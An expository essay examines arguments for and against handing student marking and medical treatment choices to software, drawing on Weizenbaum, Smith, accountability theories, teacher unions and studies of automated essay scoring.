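# Decisions that should stay with humans: the arguments over automating student grading and medical treatment choices

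## What marking and treatment choice involve, and what it means to delegate them

Marking means judging a student's work and giving it a score. Treatment choice, which clinicians also call management, means deciding what to do for a patient once someone knows or suspects what is wrong. Teachers, examiners, doctors and nurses do this work. Software can now produce an essay mark or a treatment recommendation within seconds, so schools, exam boards and health systems have to decide how much weight to give the output.

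Delegating marking or treatment choice means that a system's output determines the mark or treatment without a person making the decision. In decision support, software informs or recommends, but a person decides. People who argue about delegation often have different parts of the job in mind, such as marking a spelling test or marking a dissertation, so it helps to separate the tasks within each job first.

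### From a student's script to a grade

In England, for example, exam boards hire examiners to mark GCSEs, taken at about 16, and A levels, taken at about 18. Most examiners are current or former teachers, and according to *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), by the exams regulator Ofqual, they average 20 years of teaching and 10 of examining. They don't know whose work they are reading.

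A marker matches each answer to a mark scheme, the written rules for awarding marks. The amount of judgement this takes varies greatly with the question. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson distinguishes three kinds of scheme. An objective scheme gives one correct answer. A points-based scheme lists what earns credit, and the marker counts how many of those points the answer contains. A levels-based scheme describes several levels of quality, and the marker picks the description that fits best, then chooses an exact mark within that level. If the correct answer is "oxygen", examiners do nearly all the judging before marking begins, when they decide which misspellings to accept and whether to allow the chemical symbol. With a long essay, the marker does much of the judging while reading.

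So matching a one-word answer is mostly a factual matter, while matching an essay involves values, meaning views about what is worth more than what. Baird and Black, two assessment researchers whom Williamson cites, hold that examiners assign scores from their knowledge of the discipline, their understanding of how people learn it, and their educational and cultural values. A mark scheme can narrow the question of whether a bold argument with a shaky structure is better than a careful, dull one, but it rarely settles it.

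Some work also has merits that the marking criteria don't list. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, notes that published criteria for essays usually have between 6 and 12 items, yet one collection of possible criteria passed 50 and was still incomplete. A university teacher who finds a merit outside the list has to ignore it or break the understanding with students that only the listed criteria count. Sadler says many teachers quietly adjust the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches the grade they think the work deserves. His evidence is conversations with colleagues, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, saw something similar when they asked twelve lecturers to think aloud while marking two assignments. The lecturers judged the work as a whole, and those who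 used the written criteria did so largely afterwards, to refine, check or justify a judgement they had already made. Twelve lecturers at two universities can't represent a national exam system, where boards train examiners on the marking scheme and check them against it. But the findings do suggest that software that faithfully followed a list of criteria would mark differently from many humans. The dispute over automated grading is partly about whether that would be a fault or an improvement.

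Most English exam boards check on-screen marking with "seeds", which are answers whose marks senior examiners have agreed in advance. The board mixes these in with an examiner's real work, and an examiner whose marks differ widely from the agreed ones may have to stop and retrain. Williamson points out that an essay may have a range of legitimate marks, in which case checking an examiner against a senior colleague measures agreement rather than accuracy.

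Marks are grouped into broader classes called grades. *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025) explains that exam boards compare data on this year's students with data on earlier ones to find likely grade boundaries, and that senior examiners then read scripts on and around those boundaries and compare them with last year's. Once the boundaries are set, giving each student a grade is arithmetic, but arithmetic can't determine what standard a grade should represent.

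Summative assessment counts towards a result, whereas formative assessment only guides learning, and its main point is feedback. Some feedback is factual, such as pointing out that a line of a proof doesn't follow, but a teacher also chooses what each student most needs to hear. Sadler observes that markers who agree on an overall grade often differ substantially on the separate criteria, so two markers could give a student the same grade but advise her to fix different things.

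Finally, a student may dispute the mark. Before 2016, a review in England could change a mark just because the second examiner held a different academic opinion. Under the *New marking review and appeal arrangements* (2016), reviewers change a mark only to correct a marking error. Ofqual's rule makes sense only if two competent examiners can give different marks without either making a mistake.

### From a diagnosis to a treatment

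*Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* opens with the case of a woman whose diabetes is poorly controlled. All the biomedical evidence favours several insulin injections a day, but she lives alone, has little family support, and has arthritis so severe that she could not inject herself. Nobody disputes the diagnosis, so the only difficulty is deciding how to treat her.

Her doctor begins by listing the options. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the UK, expects that list to include doing nothing (*Decision making and consent*, 2020). The doctor then estimates each option's likely benefits, possible harms and chance of success for someone in her condition. Both steps are mostly factual, even when the facts are uncertain, but somebody has to choose which outcomes are worth estimating. The GMC tells doctors to discuss any harm that the patient would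 consider significant for any reason, and a doctor can learn which harms those are only by asking.

The fact that the woman has arthritis rules out one plan, but choosing among the rest depends on how she values their outcomes. She might accept looser control of her blood sugar to avoid having a nurse call every day, or she might welcome the nurse. Another patient with identical test results could choose differently, and neither would be wrong. The clinician and patient therefore need to talk to agree on a plan. Clinicians use the term shared decision-making for choosing together, based on the clinician's knowledge and the patient's values. *Shared Decision Making* divides the conversation into telling the patient that there is a choice, describing the options, and helping her explore her preferences and decide. The doctor may recommend an option, but must give reasons and must not press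 her to accept it.

Acting on the plan (writing the prescription, booking the operation) requires skill more than values. Following up requires both, because a blood test shows whether the drug is working, but it is again up to the patient to judge whether it is working well enough to justify the nausea.

*Enhancing therapeutic reasoning* notes that a patient's preferences do not affect which disease she has, but they directly affect which treatment is right for her. Cook, Stephenson and colleagues (2022) add in *Management reasoning scripts* that management often has no single best solution. Diagnosing a disease correctly therefore does not show that a system can choose the right treatment.

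Human clinicians can also overlook a patient's values. In ten staged consultations that Cook and colleagues analysed, some doctors assumed that effectiveness mattered more to the patient than side effects, and one delivered a fluent monologue during which the patient never spoke. The researchers picked a poor and a superior performance for each condition, so the videos can't be used to estimate how common this failure is. Software can be built with the same flaw. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) discusses IBM's Watson for Oncology, which generated cancer treatment recommendations, and warns that fixed, hidden value judgements in such a system could push medicine back towards doctors deciding for patients. She also thinks a system that let patients state their values openly could have the opposite effect.

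### How a language model produces a mark or a recommendation

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the likely next fragment, using patterns learned from a vast amount of writing. To mark a student's answer, someone gives the model the answer and the mark scheme, perhaps with a few marked examples, and it generates a score and usually some comments. Developers can also train the model further on answers that people have already marked. To get a treatment recommendation, someone gives the model the patient's details and a question, and it generates a reply in the same way.

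Older marking software applies fixed rules or a formula, and it gives the same answer the same mark every time. A language model may give the same answer different marks, and Williamson warns that the reasons it gives for a mark do not necessarily reflect how it arrived at that mark.

### Degrees of delegation

There is a lot of room between ignoring software and obeying it. Four degrees are enough for most purposes.

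| Degree | In the classroom | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Software flags answers that look unusual, and the examiner marks them. | Software calculates a patient's risk of a stroke, and doctor and patient decide what to do about it. |
| Recommends | Software suggests a mark; the teacher reads the essay and sets the mark. | Watson for Oncology suggests a cancer treatment; the oncologist and patient choose one. |
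| Acts after approval | Software marks the whole class, and the marks go out once the teacher approves or changes them. | Software prepares a prescription, which goes to the pharmacy once a doctor signs it. |
| Acts alone | Software scores a multiple-choice test and records the result. | Software changes a patient's medication list with nobody's approval. |

Most of these are illustrations rather than accounts of particular products. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for hospital leaders, uses a similar spectrum, from a system that drafts a clinical note for a doctor to review word by word to one that writes to the medication list by itself. A five-level scale for clinical autonomy makes finer distinctions.

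Strictly speaking, a decision is delegated to software only when the software acts alone. When the software needs approval to act, a named person keeps the final say and must approve, change or reject what it proposes. In practice, the distinction is less clear than it looks in the table. Williamson cites the legal scholar Tjong Tjin Tai, who argues that if an employee accepts a system's output without challenge, perhaps on an employer's instructions, the system has made the decision, even if the official procedure assigns it to a person.

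A single piece of work can also involve several degrees of delegation. An exam board might let software score the factual parts of a paper and keep examiners for the essays. It might make software the primary marker, which gives all the work a first mark while people check some or all of it. Or it might make software the sole marker, with no human judging the work, which Ofqual's rules forbid. The term "AI marking" is therefore unclear until someone specifies which step the software performs and who can overrule it.

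### Can it, does it, should it

Arguments about AI often confuse three separate questions: whether a machine can do a task, whether it does the task as well as people, and whether it should do the task.

Software can give an essay a plausible mark, but Williamson holds that no current AI system exercises academic judgement, because such judgement consists of thinking about another person's thinking. On that view, software may reproduce the results of judgement without judging. The difference will matter a great deal to someone who thinks a student is owed a reader, though perhaps not to someone who only wants the right mark.

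The obvious way to measure how well marking software performs is to check how closely it agrees with human markers. But developers can sometimes raise agreement by using features unrelated to quality, such as the length of the answer. The software's marks could then agree closely with the examiners' and still lack validity, the degree to which a mark reflects what the examiners set out to measure. Treatment choices are harder to check if the right option depends partly on what the patient values, because nobody can then write a complete answer key without consulting her.

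Even excellent accuracy would not settle whether anyone should hand over the task, because people disagree about whether accuracy is all that counts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about AI agents in general, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as of work. This raises the question of accountability, or who must explain the outcome and bear the consequences. Two other questions in the paper are whether anyone can undo the result and whether success is a matter of fact or of preference. The answers to both vary within each profession. A school can correct a wrong mark if someone notices in time, and a doctor can stop a drug that isn't helping, but a surgeon can't restore a healthy organ after removing it.

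Most people who have thought about delegating these decisions take one of three positions. Some would have a person mark the work, and the clinician and patient choose the treatment, however accurate the software becomes. Others would automate the decision wherever software is accurate, consistent, cheap or available enough to serve people better. In medicine, the physician Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors go further, arguing that keeping humans in place to correct the machine is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance", as Medical Economics reported. Many would let software propose and a person decide, hoping to get the software's speed and consistency while keeping someone answerable for the result.

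## The argument that some judgements belong to people however accurate the machine

People who want to keep marking and treatment choice in human hands often say that better software would not change their minds. The philosophical case for this position is older than any software that could do either job well. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made it in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), partly because of how people had treated ELIZA, a program he wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking out key words in what a person typed and turning them into questions. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) quotes Weizenbaum's astonishment at how quickly and deeply users became emotionally involved with it. Some enthusiastic colleagues predicted that chatbots would one day offer cheap therapy to everyone, as The New Republic recounts in *Does It Hold Up?*,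 but Weizenbaum thought nobody should build such a chatbot, even if it worked.

### Deciding, choosing and reckoning

According to Just Tech's entry on *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the book's central distinction is between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computation, so a programmer can in principle write instructions for it. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take account of non-mathematical factors such as emotions. Checking whether a student wrote "oxygen" is deciding in this sense, which is narrower than the ordinary one, and so is calculating an insulin dose from a blood sugar reading. But someone has to choose whether a bold essay deserves a higher mark than a careful one, or whether steadier blood sugar is worth a nurse's visit every day.

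Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, wrote that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer could reach. He was answering McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, who had read his book as a prediction that computers would never be clever enough to choose. Weizenbaum accepted McCarthy's other summary, that there are tasks people should not program computers to do. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes the best-known statement of this view, in which Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and that some of these may even be correct, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

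The same passage ends with a weaker claim. Since nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, Weizenbaum wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". "Always and necessarily" rules out machine judges permanently, but this claim rules them out only until somebody builds a wise one. Much of the case against delegation similarly mixes objections that would hold against a machine that never made a mistake with objections based on what machines currently lack.

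One of Weizenbaum's practical reasons for keeping some decisions from computers depends on the present limits of the technology. *What computers shouldn't do*, a set of lecture slides from the University of St Andrews, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among these decisions, and says he wanted to withhold them especially because large AI programs are incomprehensible. Someone may know how a chess program works without knowing why it made a particular move. But Weizenbaum also said, in a remark quoted by Berry, that even huge systems need not be incomprehensible. If researchers learned to explain a program's individual decisions, this objection would no longer apply.

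Deciding which tasks belong to people is also hard. Buchanan (1976), in his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, objects that criteria such as the book's rule against using computers to replace "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love" are subjective. That seems fair. Commenting on a student's dissertation probably involves respect and understanding, and marking a spelling test probably doesn't, but the rule gives little help with a history essay that a stranger marks for an exam board.

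In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith drew a more precise line between reckoning and judgment. He used "reckoning" for the calculation at which computers excel, including the pattern-finding of machine learning, and "judgment" for dispassionate deliberation by someone who is committed to getting the world right and takes responsibility for doing so. An examiner judging an essay on the First World War knows that the war happened and that the essay could be wrong about it. She may also notice that an unusual answer doesn't fit the categories in the mark scheme. A reckoning system processes the same words without any commitment to the truth of its output. Smith held that neither deep learning nor the then-current proposals for going beyond it would produce judgment, but he did not claim that no machine ever could. He feared that people would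 give reckoning systems tasks that need judgment, and that they would come to expect only reckoning from one another.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

The argument from accountability needs no theory of what goes on inside a machine:

1. If a decision can seriously wrong someone, a person must be able to answer for it, by explaining it and bearing the consequences.
2. Marks that count towards a result, and choices of treatment, can seriously wrong someone.
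3. Software cannot answer for a decision.
4. When software settles a case alone, no person can fairly answer in its place.
5. Therefore nobody should delegate these decisions to software.

Few people dispute the third premise. A language model can generate an explanation or even an apology, but it has no medical licence for a regulator to revoke, and it loses nothing if the patient dies.

The fourth premise is much more doubtful. Weizenbaum came close to it in 1972, in a passage that Berry quotes. He wrote that no human is any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and that this leaves people no basis for challenging it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the idea its usual name, the responsibility gap, in 2004. Ordinarily people are responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. The owner is to blame for ignoring the instructions, and the manufacturer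 is to blame if the machine fails even when the owner follows them. But a machine that keeps learning while in use may do something that neither could have foreseen or prevented, and it is unfair to blame people for what they could not control. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover some of the harm they do.

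His argument fits some marking and treatment software better than others. An exam board could fix a model before the exam season and test it on thousands of scripts. It still couldn't predict the mark for a particular essay, but it could estimate how often the marks would be wrong. If the board chose to use the model knowing that estimate, it would be fair to blame the board for a bad choice.

The main reply to the accountability argument is that institutions can answer for machines. Benjamin Kuipers, then at MIT's AI laboratory, drew on Weizenbaum's own worry in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976). He argued that until anyone knows what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, people must make it clear that "a human is responsible for any act of a machine". On this view, responsibility is partly something people assign in advance, so a gap in responsibility is a failure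 to assign it. Institutions already answer for decisions that their senior staff never saw. When a student disputes a GCSE mark, the exam board has to deal with the dispute, whichever examiner read the script.

Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that American legislatures have long handed decisions to public agencies that know far more about the subject than the legislators or the courts do. Under administrative law, a court can check that an agency gave reasons and considered all the evidence, even though it often can't tell whether the agency decided correctly. Caputo is writing about the regulation of AI, but exam boards and hospitals that use software could also owe people reasons and a review of all the evidence.

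One of those requirements is that an agency give its true reasons, not plausible ones invented afterwards. This would be hard to meet with a language model because, as Williamson warned, its stated reasons for a mark may not be the real ones. A board could apologise to a student and correct her result, yet be unable to tell her honestly why she lost four marks the first time. Caputo thinks tools for examining a model's internal workings might eventually give a better guarantee of true reasons than courts get from human officials. Human markers don't always meet the standard either. The lecturers Bloxham and colleagues studied often judged the work first and turned to the written criteria afterwards.

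So the fourth premise is false if answering for a decision means explaining the policy behind it, correcting errors and compensating people for harm. It is more plausible if answering for a decision means defending the particular judgement as one's own, because no person has made that judgement when software acts alone.

A perfectly accurate machine would weaken the argument but not entirely defeat it, because there would be no errors to blame anyone for. But when several marks are defensible, or the right treatment depends on what the patient values, even a faultless machine is choosing one acceptable answer from several. A student given the lowest defensible mark can reasonably ask a person to justify that choice.

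### Being judged without being understood

A different argument concerns how a decision treats the person it is about:

1. To judge someone's work, or decide what should happen to her body, in a way that respects her, the judge must be able to understand her.
2. Software cannot understand her.
3. So a decision that software makes about her fails to respect her, even if it is correct.
4. Nobody should make important decisions about people in ways that fail to respect them.
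5. Therefore nobody should delegate these decisions to software.

Weizenbaum argued generally that treating a person as less than a whole person dehumanises them. A surgeon, for example, has to keep a psychological distance from the patient while cutting, but should still remember that the patient is more than a body to cut and sew. He thought many surgeons forget this and come to see everyone, including themselves, as objects. He feared that therapy from a machine would teach patients to see themselves in the same way. When McCarthy asked what could be wrong with machine therapy if it cured people, Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what the patient loses in exchange.

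The two claims here need different kinds of support. The claim that machine therapy damages people's view of themselves is empirical, and researchers could test it by following patients who use it. The claim about respect doesn't depend on any effect, so it would hold even for a patient who felt fine afterwards. The surgeon example also shows that having a human in charge doesn't guarantee respect. The doctor in Cook and colleagues' staged consultation was presumably capable of understanding the patient, but he gave himself no chance to because he talked fluently while she never spoke.

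As for the second premise, Weizenbaum argued that a computer can't be brought up as a human being is, so its intelligence must remain alien to some human affairs. Kuipers agreed that the cultural gulf would be enormous, but he thought it made computers unsuitable as psychiatrists and judges on technical rather than moral grounds, because those jobs require sharing a great deal of culture with the people they deal with. If Kuipers is right, the objection would no longer apply to a machine that bridged the gulf. Current language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, though they haven't lived through any of what it describes, and people still disagree about whether such learning amounts to understanding.

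The best reply to the first premise is that people routinely accept impersonal treatment. A minimum driving age applies regardless of how mature a particular 15-year-old is, and hardly anyone considers it an insult. GCSE papers are marked blind, and most students would be alarmed if they weren't, because an examiner who knew the student might be biased. The legal scholar Aziz Huq therefore doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision.

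Defenders of the argument can answer that blind marking hides the student but not her work, and the examiner still has to follow an argument that she wrote for somebody to follow. This suggests a narrower first premise, that the judge must understand whatever he is judging. An examiner must understand the script, while whoever chooses a treatment must understand much more of the person, because the right option depends on how the patient lives and what she can put up with. The amended argument is therefore stronger for treatment than for marking, and stronger for marking an essay than a one-word answer.

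A student or patient might agree to let a machine decide. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, hold that human dignity can't be reduced to calculation, and they propose limits on high-stakes automation that nominal consent cannot override. Their subject is personal data, but the distinction between nominal and real consent is useful here too. A patient who accepts software because no doctor is available has not consented in the same way as one who understands both options and prefers the software. Refusing the second patient's choice would be much harder to justify as a way of protecting her dignity.

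Unlike objections about error, the argument from respect applies even to a perfectly accurate machine, because a machine could get the answer right without understanding the person. If a machine did understand the person, the argument would no longer apply, and anyone who still objected would need another reason, such as the value of a relationship between human beings.

### Having something at stake

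Smith's account of judgment suggests an argument that starts from what the judge cares about:

1. Judgement requires the judge to care about getting the answer right.
2. Caring requires a stake, in the sense that the outcome must matter to the judge.
3. Nothing matters to software.
4. So software cannot exercise judgement.
5. Marking essays and choosing treatments require judgement.
6. Therefore nobody should delegate them to software.

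One reply is that having a stake can make people judge worse. A teacher whose school needs better results has a reason to mark generously, and a surgeon paid per operation has a reason to operate. Judges step aside from cases where they have a financial interest. If software has no stake, that could count in its favour, although the company that sells it may well have one and can build its interests into the product.

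This reply works better against the word "stake" than against the idea. Wanting a particular result is different from wanting the right one, and Smith's dispassionate judge needs only the second. An examiner who gains nothing from any particular mark may still reread a borderline script because being unfair would bother her. The second premise should therefore say that the judge must care about getting the answer right, even if she has no interest in who does well.

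The step to the conclusion has a bigger problem. Suppose software that cares about nothing gives every essay the same mark a conscientious examiner would. The argument shows that the software hasn't judged the essays, but not why anyone should mind. One possible reason is that an uncaring system will eventually fail, because nothing makes it stop and reconsider when it meets a case nobody foresaw. That is a serious worry about real software, and close to Smith's own, but it is about reliability, so by definition it doesn't apply to a perfectly accurate machine. Smith also published his book three years before ChatGPT's release, so anyone relying on his view of what reckoning can't achieve has to check it against newer systems. The other possible reason is that students and patients deserve someone who cares about them. That may be true, but it is a version of the argument from respect. The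 argument from a stake therefore adds little of its own once accuracy is no longer in doubt.

### The non-delegable core

The most developed recent version of the accountability argument comes from the study of government. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) describe a "non-delegable core" of decisions that governments cannot legitimately hand to algorithms, however capable the algorithms are. A decision belongs to the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or context-dependent moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. For these decisions, a human must be present in the act of deciding. Supervising from a distance or reviewing outputs afterwards is not enough.

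Engin and colleagues argue that authority has to trace back to someone who bears responsibility for it and whom others can overrule, punish or remove. They distinguish this view from Weizenbaum's, which they take to rest on computers' lack of compassion and wisdom, and they leave open whether humans judge better than machines. An institution can make software "answerable" by logging its outputs and auditing its performance, but that doesn't make the software accountable. On their account, greater accuracy makes the problem worse, because officials find it harder to second-guess a system that performs better and are more likely to defer to it.

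Engin and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that the software's decisions are already human ones if people wrote the rules it follows. They reply that decisions in the core are the ones that rules written in advance cannot settle. The second is that another AI system could check the first. They reply that this would lengthen the chain of authority without reaching a person. The third, which they think is the strongest, is that good software can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept that these gains are real and improve what the system does, but say that the gains do not settle who is accountable for it.

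That last reply will not satisfy someone who believes that institutions can answer for machines. The official who chose the system, tested it and can lose her job over it looks like an accountable human. Engin and colleagues would say that she was not present when the system made the decision, but her absence matters only if the case needed something that the rules could not supply. Their example of Robodebt, an Australian scheme that issued automated debt notices, supports them only in part. The government progressively removed human review of the notices, hundreds of thousands of debts later turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. This shows that an institution can thoroughly lose track of who is responsible, but not that there was nobody to hold responsible.

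Engin and colleagues leave others to work out where the core begins and ends in particular fields, and they don't apply the criteria to marking or treatment. A reasonable application looks like this:

| Criterion | Marking | Treatment choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Rarely: an exam board can usually put a wrong mark right. | Often: people have a right to decide what others do to their bodies. |
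| Coercive power | Hardly ever. | Only when doctors treat someone against her will. |
| Irreversible consequences | Sometimes: a correction may come after a university place has gone. | Often for surgery, less often for a drug that the patient can stop. |
| Moral judgement that depends on context | Doubtful: marking an essay involves values, but mostly scholarly ones. | Yes, when one option offers a longer life and another a more comfortable one. |

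Treatment meets more of the criteria, but the core covers only governing decisions. A doctor who forcibly treats a detained psychiatric patient is directly exercising public authority, but one who recommends an operation to a willing patient isn't governing her. Even if the criteria did apply to that operation, the patient might be the human they require. They would then rule out software operating on its own initiative, but wouldn't show that a doctor must take part in the choice.

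Marking is harder to classify because the paper is inconsistent about what belongs in the core. When Engin and colleagues state their principle, they treat contextual moral judgement as enough by itself to put a decision in the core. But in their conclusion they write that the core does not apply where no fundamental right, coercive power or irreversible consequence is at stake. Under the first version, an essay in a national exam might just qualify, if its marker has to make moral judgements as well as scholarly ones. Under the second, most marking falls outside the core, and a one-word answer falls outside under either.

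Engin and colleagues also recognise harms that can't be seen in any single decision. If one model marked every script in the country and slightly undervalued a particular style of writing, each mark might be defensible even though thousands of students lost out. For such harms, they ask for continuous monitoring by an institution with the power to correct them, rather than human involvement in every decision. They are mainly concerned with damage to public debate and democracy, so applying the idea to exams stretches it. Their approach would also permit a good deal of automated marking, as long as such an institution monitored it.

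## The argument that a grade should come from a teacher

Engin and colleagues' criteria leave most marking outside the core, but many teachers object to automated marking because they care about what marking does for teaching and writing. These reasons are unrelated to government authority.

Marc Watkins, who trains teachers to use AI at the University of Mississippi, distinguishes automating logistics from automating judgement. His *What We Give Up When We Let AI Decide* gives Gradescope as an example of the first. Many maths courses use it to scan and organise handwritten answers so that teachers can see and mark them more easily. A language model that reads an essay and generates a grade takes over the thinking as well. The line can blur, since software that groups similar answers has already judged which ones are alike, but the teacher's role is very different in the two cases.

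Watkins holds that a machine may assist a person's assessment but never replace it, even when the software works well. He accepts the results reported by Panos Ipeirotis, a professor who had an AI voice agent examine his students orally and three language models grade the transcripts, for about $15. Ipeirotis read the transcripts too and found the models less biased than he was. In his survey, 70% of the students agreed that the exam tested their understanding, though only 13% preferred the format.

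### Knowing the student

In Newstalk ZB's *Educators 'not convinced' AI fit to grade school assessments* (2025), Chris Abercrombie, president of New Zealand's Post Primary Teachers' Association (PPTA), said that teachers sometimes have to read between the lines to work out what a student means. According to the Otago Daily Times, a paper for the union's 2026 conference adds that marking is how many teachers "know" their students. A teacher marking essays might discover that one student understands the novel but can't organise a paragraph, while another writes a well-organised essay but has misread the ending. She can use that in the next lesson, whereas from scores alone she would learn only who did badly.

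A lot of marking is too hurried to work like this. John Warner, who taught writing at American colleges for years without a permanent post, is one of the fiercest opponents of AI grading. Yet in *If You Use AI to Grade Student Writing* he recalls collecting 100 or more pieces on a Thursday and having to return them, with comments, by Tuesday. At 15 minutes each, that is at least 25 hours of reading in five days. Warner's remedy is better working conditions, and he tells teachers who find the essays boring to set more interesting ones. His advice may be right, but it doesn't help a teacher whose school won't hire anyone else this year.

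Software could also give teachers more time for their students. Ghazali Abdul Wahab, an English teacher in Singapore, is piloting Markly, a government tool that drafts comments on essays for teachers to check. In The Straits Times' *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, he estimates that marking six drafts from a class by hand would take almost a whole term, and that Markly cuts this to three weeks. He chooses not to use its grades. Jen Roberts, a teacher in San Diego with 180 students, told Education Week (2025) that giving feedback takes her much longer than grading. When she uses AI on short practice paragraphs, she reads and scores each one before asking the software for a score and comments.

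Both teachers keep some of the contact with students' work that the PPTA paper describes as valuable. Neither case shows whether checking a machine's comments teaches a teacher as much about her students as writing her own. The hours saved may well not go to students, either. In one of the scenarios Watkins wrote for a discussion with colleagues, a lecturer saves 10 to 15 hours a week and spends them on research that advances his career. In another, the university responds to quicker marking by putting more students in each class. These cases are invented, but the incentives behind them are real, so any gain in teaching time depends on the school's willingness to protect it.

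An older difficulty with this argument comes from English teachers themselves. In 1993 the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE), the main professional body for the subject in the US, voted that teachers should avoid grading students' writing as far as possible. Marilyn Cooper, a sponsor of the resolution, said that a teacher "cannot be a coach and an evaluator" at the same time, as Viadero (1993) reported. Cooper wasn't proposing that anyone else should do the grading. But if she was right about the conflict, a teacher's close relationship with a student is a reason to read and comment on the work, and possibly a reason not to grade it.

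### How teachers learn to judge

The PPTA paper also argues that marking helps teachers develop professionally. Teachers who mark external assessments, meaning work from other people's students, consistently describe it as valuable training in what the standards are and how students respond to questions. A teacher who sees only her own class can easily lose track of what an average answer looks like elsewhere. NCTE's *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* (2013) similarly recommended that teams of teachers assess portfolios of students' work together, partly because they would learn to describe good writing and pick up ideas for lessons.

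Daisy Christodoulou agrees, even though she runs No More Marking, a company that sells AI assessment of students' writing. In Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, she compares marking to the routine work of junior lawyers, who become senior lawyers by doing it, even though software may do it very well. In New Zealand, automated marking of literacy and numeracy tests has helped to cut the number of human check markers from 100 in 2024 to 34 in 2026, so fewer people now get experience of marking.

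The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah takes a different view in his advice column for The New York Times Magazine. In *Can I Use A.I. to Grade My Students’ Papers?*, Appiah (2024) tells a schoolteacher, "You already know how to grade papers; you don't need the practice." This is plausible for an experienced teacher marking a familiar assignment, but much less so for someone in her first year. Even experts can disagree. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes Estonia's final school exam, in which two experts mark each essay blind and a third reads it if their scores differ by more than 30%. In 2024, 8.5% of essays needed a third reader. Practice alone evidently doesn't keep markers consistent, which suggests that teachers learn the standard by comparing their marks with other people's.

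If teachers should mark because they learn from it, they don't have to mark everything. No More Marking's system works by comparing pairs of essays and deciding which is better. People make 10% of the judgements and AI makes the rest, which Christodoulou says is enough for people to see every piece of writing twice. A school could go further and have its teachers mark and discuss a sample together while software marked the rest. The argument from professional learning justifies enough marking to train teachers, but it doesn't show that the teacher's mark should be the one that counts. And if the software's marks were fairer, the school would have to explain why this year's students should accept less fair marks for the sake of their teachers' training.

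The PPTA paper recommends that the union oppose full automation of high-stakes marking but support a mixed model in which AI assists and teachers keep control. It also reports that some members are "all for it" because it would save them time, provided that a teacher remains responsible.

### A writer deserves a reader

Warner bases his own case on the purpose of writing. He has opposed automated grading since 2013, when companies offering huge online courses hoped that software could mark the essays. He thinks that plan failed partly because the technology was poor and partly because people valued "the human exchange of reading and writing". He thinks even a convincing simulation of reading lacks that value. Also in 2013, NCTE argued that machine scoring takes away the purpose of written communication and implies to students that their writing isn't worth their time, because reading it isn't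 worth their teachers' time.

This argument differs from the complaint about being judged without being understood, because it would apply even if nobody graded the essay. Suppose a teacher asks her class to persuade her that the voting age should be 16, then throws the essays away unread. She hasn't judged her students, but she has let them down, because she asked them to persuade her and never intended to read what they wrote. Strictly, then, the argument requires the teacher only to read the essays, not to grade them. Warner wants AI out of grading altogether, but most of what he describes would be preserved if a teacher read and responded to every essay while software calculated the score.

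The argument also applies less well to exams than to some other writing, because an exam candidate writes for a stranger who never replies, so there is hardly an exchange to protect. Some parents still want a human reader, or at least want to know whether there is one. Network for Public Education's *The Fraud of Computer Scoring on the Common Core Exams* recounts that in 2016 several American parent groups wrote to state education officials to ask whether families could find out if a person or a machine had scored their child's English exam.

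At the other extreme, a student practising introductions may not need a teacher to read every attempt. NCTE says that students need years of practice with "copious, meaningful feedback", and a teacher with 180 students can't provide much of that alone. Software that comments on early drafts might leave her enough time to read the final one properly. Warner would reply that learning needs friction and that efficiency is the wrong goal. But a student who waits two weeks for a comment also has little exchange with the teacher.

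### Writing for the machine

NCTE's statement also predicts that students will learn to write what a machine rewards if they know it will mark their work. The best-known demonstration that scoring programs can reward nonsense came from Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT. In 2014 he and a group of students built the BABEL Generator, which turned up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay. Commercial scoring programs gave its essays high marks.

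Perelman had already argued in 2012 that e-rater, a program made by the testing company ETS, relied on measures such as word length and sentence length, which are not the same as writing ability. In a 2011 test of the program described in NCTE's bibliography, a newspaper reporter submitted his best effort and a long, pompous essay full of nonsense about shoe-eating and green swamp toads. On a six-point scale, e-rater gave his best effort 5 and the nonsense 6, while an English teacher gave them 6+ and 1.

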